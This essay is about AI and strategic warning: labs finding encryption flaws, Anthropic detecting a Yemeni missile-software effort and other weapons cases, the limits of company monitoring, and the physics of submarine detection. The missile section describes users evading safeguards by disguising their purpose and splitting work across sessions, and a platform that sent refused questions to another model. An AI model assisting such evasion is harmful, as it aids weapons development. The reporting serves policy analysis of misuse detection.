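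Knowing that a discovery is possible also helps a rival, as it helped Soviet engineers after Hiroshima. But while the physicists who withheld their fission papers needed only a few dozen colleagues to cooperate, banks, hospitals and software companies around the world cannot replace their encryption in secret, and most will not start without being told why.

A public warning reduces the danger if it saves the defenders more time than it saves the rival. Suppose that without a warning the defenders would take eight years to switch and a rival would take six to find the flaw, so the defenders would be exposed for two years. If the warning cuts the switch to five years and the rival's search to four, the exposure falls to one year. If the switch takes five years but the search takes only two, the exposure rises to three.

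If the rival has already found the flaw, it learns nothing new from the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on this possibility, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restrictions on their research would hurt both companies commercially, but the argument is sound, if limited.

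The Trump administration was more worried about theft. According to VandeHei, it asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed. A pause would leave less to steal, but it could not stop a Chinese laboratory from running the same search on its own models.

Announcing that a flaw existed but withholding the method was probably the right compromise. The list of methods to remove may have helped rivals more than the announcement did, but operators could hardly have acted without it.

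### Missile software in northern Yemen

The encryption findings came from the companies' own research. Anthropic learned about the missile work from its customers' conversations and published the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) notes that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area. The group used Claude in place of human engineers to write the software that steers and steadies a missile. It ran several copies of the model at once, with separate jobs such as writing and checking code.

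The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single conversation revealed the whole plan. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The company says only that it noticed the activity during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It then banned the accounts and passed information to government and industry partners.

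By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours it asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong, so the test appears to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

A satellite might have detected the launch, but the conversations also showed that the engineers thought it had failed and were working quickly to fix it. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, which can mean finding out only after the weapon has been fired. Anthropic saw this one while the group was still trying to make a demonstration work. How much earlier that was is unknown, because nobody has disclosed what intelligence agencies already knew. The range would not have surprised them, since the Houthis had already fired missiles at Israel from a similar distance. An ability to develop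 such missiles without outside engineers would have been more important news.

It is also unclear how much Claude helped. The security specialist Bruce Schneier expects more cases like this because AI spreads expertise to more people (Schneier 2026, *Using AI for Weapons Development*). A reader of his blog replied that university rocket clubs do comparable work without AI. Anthropic says the people in its weapons cases already had relevant expertise and hardware. This dispute matters less for technology warning than it seems to, because the questions put to Claude would have exposed the programme even if the answers had been useless.

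The company found five other cases connected with conventional weapons, three in China and two in Russia. One Chinese user was building software to plan attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, which is unusually direct evidence of the software's purpose.

Another Chinese user led a three-person team that collected public information on American directed-energy weapons, such as microwave devices for disabling drones. The team ranked its sources by credibility and drew up a checklist for a further 12 months of monitoring. Anthropic could therefore observe another country's technology warning work and see which American weapons worried that country.

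### What company monitoring misses

How much a company can see depends on how people reach its model.

| How people use the model | What the company can see |
|---|---|
| Their own account | Conversations, though users may split up or disguise the work |
| A reseller's account | Conversations, but not reliably whose they are |
| A service that keeps no records | Little or nothing to examine afterwards |
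| A model downloaded to their own computers | Nothing |

Anthropic found one reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Another platform, which virologists used, relied on a service that kept no records and sent questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned its accounts, but the operator was back within days.

Downloadable models are the largest gap in monitoring, although the best ones are still weaker than the best models on monitored services. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested models on writing flight software for a simulated drone that had to hit a vehicle. Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded on 20% of launches across all settings, compared with 1.6% for Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model. In the easiest setting, the figures were 80% and 15%. These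 tests were only simulations, but they suggest that a weapons group still has a reason to risk using a monitored service.

That reason will disappear once a downloadable model is good enough for the group's job, even if better ones exist. The Chinese user who planned attacks on air defences was already running a private model alongside Claude. Someone who gives the sensitive questions to a private model and the rest to Claude could look like an ordinary programmer.

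Banning an account also means the company can no longer monitor it. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so it may have continued its work unseen. An intelligence agency might have preferred to keep watching, but a company that knowingly let its model help a missile programme would be taking a grave risk. The company could block dangerous answers and leave the account open for a while, though a suspicious user would soon notice.

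Monitoring is most likely to catch careless people. Anthropic observes that users who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated. Some researchers may not know that their work has a harmful purpose. Most of the thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought their research was basic or defensive, so their questions to a model would have been sincere. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

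### Privacy and dependence on the companies

Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that anyone who uses Claude to write software is letting Anthropic search through that software. The complaint is reasonable, because to find a few weapons engineers, a company must be able to examine the work of a vast number of innocent customers, including their trade secrets. Anthropic argues that it needs to keep some data to detect misuse.

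Monitoring customers' conversations has practical limits as well as moral ones. The more thoroughly companies search, the more reason customers have to choose services that keep no records, or to download a model. Foreign customers may be especially quick to leave if they think an American company is passing their conversations to the US government. A state that knows about the monitoring could also use it to deceive, by having a few engineers ask detailed questions about a weapon it does not intend to build.

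Pruet and colleagues argue that security planning will depend on information from AI companies, just as Cold War thinking about deterrence depended on nuclear scientists. But most nuclear weapons scientists worked for governments or their contractors. An AI company has much more freedom to decide what to look for and what to publish, and it has commercial interests. Anthropic's September report accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models, for example, and the company first sold shares to the public on 19 November, about two weeks before the encryption announcement. Officials need a way to check the company's findings and to learn what it left out, although none of this shows that the findings are wrong.

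VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and has occasionally slowed them down. The American government could also agree with companies in advance on which discoveries they must report and how quickly, so that an executive would not have to decide on the day. Other governments have no such access to American models. Britain heard about the encryption flaws from the NSA, and a country without such an ally would have had to wait for the public announcement.

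## Submarine detection and the breakthrough that has not come

Governments learned of the encryption flaws only after AI companies had found them. They may have more time to prepare for a reliable way to find submarines in the open ocean, a breakthrough strategists have feared for decades. No country appears to have made it yet, so governments can still watch for it.

### Why missile submarines matter

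A country with nuclear weapons deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat is credible only if an attacker cannot destroy all of those weapons first. The weapons carried by missile submarines are the hardest to destroy because the submarines are hard to find. The MIT student Coy (2025) notes in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* that sinking a missile submarine is not especially difficult once an enemy has located it.

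The American Trident II missile can fly about 12,000 km. A circle of that radius around Beijing covers about two-thirds of the Earth's surface, including most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. To disarm the United States, China would have to find every American missile submarine in that area at about the same time. Britain is more vulnerable because it often has only one missile submarine on patrol.

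These submarines also serve for decades. The US Navy plans to buy twelve of the new Columbia class. According to Generous and colleagues, construction of the first formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. So its designers had to guess what sensors a rival might have half a century later.

### A century of progress in ten years

Pruet and colleagues use the Columbia class to illustrate, not forecast, what AI could do to such plans. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030, the following decade would bring a century of progress, and navies in 2040 would have the sensors otherwise expected in 2130. Detection would then be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the time the class retires, even though the last of the twelve submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

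Generous and colleagues compare the problem to two clocks, one marking how fast a country develops its defences and the other how fast science gives its rivals new options. Defence planners have relied on the two keeping pace, but AI could speed up science far more than procurement. As evidence, the paper cites advances in protein structure, weather simulation and new materials. Its arithmetic is easy to check.

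The claim that protein prediction would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold without AI assumes that accuracy would have kept rising in a straight line. It rose from 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that rate would have reached 80% in 2075. If accuracy had instead grown by the same percentage each year, it would have reached 80% in about 2040. AlphaFold passed 80% in 2020, so AI saved about 20 to 55 years, depending on which trend would have continued.

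FourCastNet, an AI weather model that appeared in 2022, runs about 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would need 15.5 doublings, or about 23 years, to provide the same gain by 2045. This calculation accounts only for the model's speed. Its knowledge of weather came from decades of records, and nobody has published similar records of quiet submarines passing a sensor.

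The weakest figure is the 160 years' worth of new materials, because it counts compounds that an AI system had only predicted. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the proposed compounds in 2024 and found little evidence that any of them combined novelty, credibility and usefulness. The count therefore greatly exaggerates how far materials science advanced.

### How far a magnetic sensor can reach

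Many of these fears involve the magnetometer, a sensor that measures magnetic fields. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's field, and navies have used magnetometers to look for that distortion since the Second World War. Quantum magnetometers, which measure fields through their effect on atoms, electrons or superconducting circuits, can be extremely sensitive. The American navy's current detector is a quantum magnetometer that uses helium atoms.

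From a distance, a submarine's field resembles that of a bar magnet and weakens with the cube of the distance. The maximum range is:

*range = (μ₀ × m ÷ 2πB)^(1/3)*

Here *m* is the submarine's magnetic strength, *B* is the weakest signal the sensor can detect, and μ₀ is a physical constant. The table uses Coy's approximate figure of one million ampere square metres for the magnetic strength of a Columbia-class submarine. Signals are in picotesla, or trillionths of a tesla; the Earth's field is about 50 million picotesla. The last column is 300 million square kilometres of ocean divided by the area one sensor could cover.

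| Weakest usable signal | Maximum range | Sensors to watch every ocean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 picotesla | 2.7 km | 13 million |
| 1 picotesla | 5.8 km | 2.8 million |
| 0.1 picotesla | 13 km | 600,000 |
| 0.01 picotesla | 27 km | 130,000 |
| 0.001 picotesla | 58 km | 28,000 |

A sensor 1,000 times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Real ranges are probably much shorter. In *Schrodinger's Technology Is Here and Not*, Lindsay Rand (2023) assumes that a submarine hides 99% of its magnetic field and that a sensor needs a signal ten times the minimum it can detect to avoid false alarms. She estimates a range of about 200 metres for a sensor with a sensitivity of 1 picotesla and 1,800 metres for one with a sensitivity of 0.001 picotesla. The manufacturer of the American detector claims 1,200 metres but does not specify the target or the conditions.

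Noise also limits detection range. In one experiment with an airborne magnetometer, random fluctuations of about 10 picotesla remained after researchers had processed the signal to remove noise. Existing detectors can sense fields less than a tenth as strong. According to the first row of the table, 10 picotesla of noise would limit the range to under 3 km however sensitive the magnetometer was. Hospitals use superconducting sensors to detect fields of about 0.1 picotesla from the brain, but they can shield the room from outside magnetism. A navy can't shield its sensors that way without also blocking the submarine's field.

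Better processing could help more than better sensors. Subtracting one magnetometer's readings from another's removes the background that both pick up. Rand cites a study in which linking sensors through quantum entanglement cut noise by about 25%, but that adds only about 10% to the range under the cube-root rule.

Navies can also reduce a submarine's magnetic signal. They already demagnetise hulls in port, and could do so more often, fit coils that cancel the remaining field, or build hulls from titanium, as the Soviet Union sometimes did. Making *m* ten times smaller cancels a tenfold improvement in the sensor. A submarine's gravitational signal is harder to reduce because it comes from the submarine's mass. But the gravity sensor Rand describes would reach only about 200 metres, and American submarines can dive to at least 240 metres.

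A rival could follow each submarine from port instead of watching every ocean. The National Security Policy Center (2026) describes a 50-ton Chinese underwater drone with a top speed of 12 knots and a range of 450 nautical miles at 5 knots. At that speed it could run for less than four days, and a missile submarine, which can travel at 20 knots, can outrun it. If the drone lost the submarine, it would need new information to find it again.

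### Are the seas becoming transparent?

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) surveys the technologies that people expect to expose submarines, and concludes that they are highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades. An abstract for a talk by Sanchez gives the reasons. Quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not overcome the problems that limit detection now. Satellites and lidar, which uses laser light, would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future. The best prospect is using AI to analyse passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, but published results suggest only gradual improvement. Sanchez assessed AI from unclassified work, so secret progress could change that judgement.

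*AI below the waterline* (2026), a September Brookings study by Bruce Jones and David Victor, reaches a similar conclusion, that the laws of physics keep the seas opaque "for now". As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", networks of connected devices for finding and attacking targets, so stealth will matter more under water than connections. An aerial drone can send video by radio, but radio waves barely penetrate seawater, and sound carries much less data and may reveal the sender. Jones also told O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, that physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with an underwater drone.

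This is a good argument against swarms of submerged drones, but it applies less to sensors connected by cable. David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering, thinks seabed cables could act as sensors and quantum magnetometers might detect hulls tens of kilometres away. His article, which also appeared in Asia Times, raises the possibility of transparent oceans by the 2030s.

His claim about magnetometers is hard to accept. At 30 km, the submarine in the table above would produce a signal of about 0.007 picotesla, more than 1,000 times weaker than the noise in the airborne experiment. Cables are a more serious possibility because they can monitor sound continuously and send all their data ashore, where computers can compare it with other evidence.

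A stronger argument, which does not depend on any one sensor, comes from the naval analyst Bryan Clark. IEEE Spectrum's *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth* (2024) reports his view that submarines are approaching the limits that physics and cost place on making them quieter, while detection keeps improving. If he is right, many small gains in detection could make submarines vulnerable. Sanchez's survey is only a partial answer to this, because "evolutionary" progress can still add up over the roughly 50 years a class remains in service.

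People have predicted before that the oceans would become transparent, meaning that submarines could no longer hide in them. By the late 1980s, researchers were studying how to find submarines by their wakes, magnetism and gravity. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) describes an Australian study that concluded the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s. The Hoover Institution expects new sensors and drones to matter most in the late 2030s and 2040s, if they overcome serious development problems.

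Missile submarines are still hard to find despite older hopes of a breakthrough, but the dates given in recent forecasts have not yet arrived. Submarines have lost their protection before. German U-boats were deadly early in the Second World War, until Allied radar, aircraft and codebreaking made them easy to hunt.

### Whether AI speeds up physical science

Mathematics suits AI, which solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and a correct proof needs no further test. A submarine detector, by contrast, has to work in bad weather and against a crew that is trying to hide.

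Pruet and colleagues quote two very different expectations for how AI will affect science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold acceleration as in the submarine illustration. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI might slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, so that researchers keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

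Some scientific discoveries are delayed because researchers don't know about one another's ideas. Generous and colleagues cite a study of important materials discoveries that needed ideas from different researchers. If those researchers were several contacts apart, discovery was more than 50% slower on average, and in some cases took over a decade longer. An AI model that has read about both fields could remove much of this delay, but someone would still have to build and test the device.

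Suppose that theory, design and data analysis take half the time needed to develop a detector, while manufacturing and sea trials take the other half. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall gain is:

*1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.8*

The decade from 2030 would then bring roughly 18 years of progress instead of a century. Even if the first half of development took no time, the whole process would only be twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to remove 90% of the total time, including most of the time spent on manufacturing and trials.

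Analysing recorded sound is the part of submarine detection most like mathematics, because a navy can record its own submarines, note where they were, and then test thousands of programs on the recordings without going back to sea. This fits Sanchez's finding that AI can improve sonar more than new sensors can. But a program that performs well on those recordings may fail to detect a rival's newest submarine, because the recordings don't include it.

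### What to watch for

A superconductor that needed little cooling could make it practical to deploy very sensitive magnetometers in large numbers. AI has shown promise in the search for such a material, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough as of February 2026.

Chinese researchers published a test of a drone-mounted quantum sensor in April 2025, according to 19FortyFive. The National Security Journal reports that the sensor would match the sensitivity of the detector NATO allies use, at a much lower cost. If so, its main advantage is that China could afford more sensors. The US Navy is also paying for better magnetic detection, but the contract described in Ocean Science & Technology's *Charles River to Develop MAGNETO Submarine Detection System for U.S. Navy* is worth less than $1 million, too little to pay for an ocean network.

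China is also building a sensor network that extends from the seabed to space. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe an August 2025 exercise in which Chinese and Russian forces shared vessel tracks and information about the sea in real time. The exercise is good evidence that they can exchange data, but not that they can find a quiet submarine. Brookes (2026), in testimony to a US commission, says China wants to control key areas and make enemy submarines withdraw. Andrew Erickson (2026) describes China's submarine hunting as improving near its coast but much more limited farther out. The improvement already matters for American attack submarines, which may have to operate near China, but much less for missile submarines, which can stay thousands of kilometres away.

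Analysts should discount dramatic claims that come without such evidence. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, advises scepticism about quantum radar as a "submarine killer", because the radar would have a short range and suffer from noise.

The lead times below are rough estimates based on earlier programmes. Britain took four years to go from the Daventry test to a continuous radar watch, and Lockheed took eight to go from a model test of its stealth design to an aircraft in service. Large underwater drones may take longer. O'Connor reports that the American Orca is about five years late and that another drone, Manta Ray, should be operational in about a decade.

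| Indicator | Rough lead time | What the threatened navy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories reproduce a superconductor that needs little cooling | 15 years or more | Design a new class of submarine |
| A sensor clearly outperforms existing detectors in real sea noise | 8 to 12 years | Change submarines still under construction |
| A rival repeatedly maps the magnetic background where missile submarines patrol | 5 to 10 years | Fit existing submarines with coils that cancel their fields |
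| A rival orders thousands of sensors or long sensing cables | 4 to 8 years | Develop decoys and ways to disable the network |
| The network spreads from coastal seas into the open ocean | 2 to 5 years | Move patrols to other areas |
| In repeated sea trials, the network finds quiet submarines that are trying to hide | Under 2 years | Demagnetise hulls more often and rely more on other nuclear forces |

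Only the first indicator leaves ample time to build a new class of submarine, since the first Columbia submarine will take 11 years to build even after its designers have finished most of their work. The early indicators also have harmless explanations. Superconductors would be valuable in power grids and hospitals, and geologists make magnetic maps too. A navy that reacted to every promising material would waste a lot of money, and Rand warns that hedging against an unproven technology can encourage rivals to compete over it.

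An improvement in sonar software could happen without most of what the table lists. A rival that already had microphones on the seabed could install a better program in weeks, with no new sensor or factory order for anyone to see. The best indicators would be less direct, such as sonar specialists moving to an AI laboratory, or a navy repeatedly sending its own submarines past the same microphones to collect recordings. Analysts might get a year or two of warning if they noticed the recording runs, but almost none if they waited until the rival's ships started turning up wherever a submarine was hiding.
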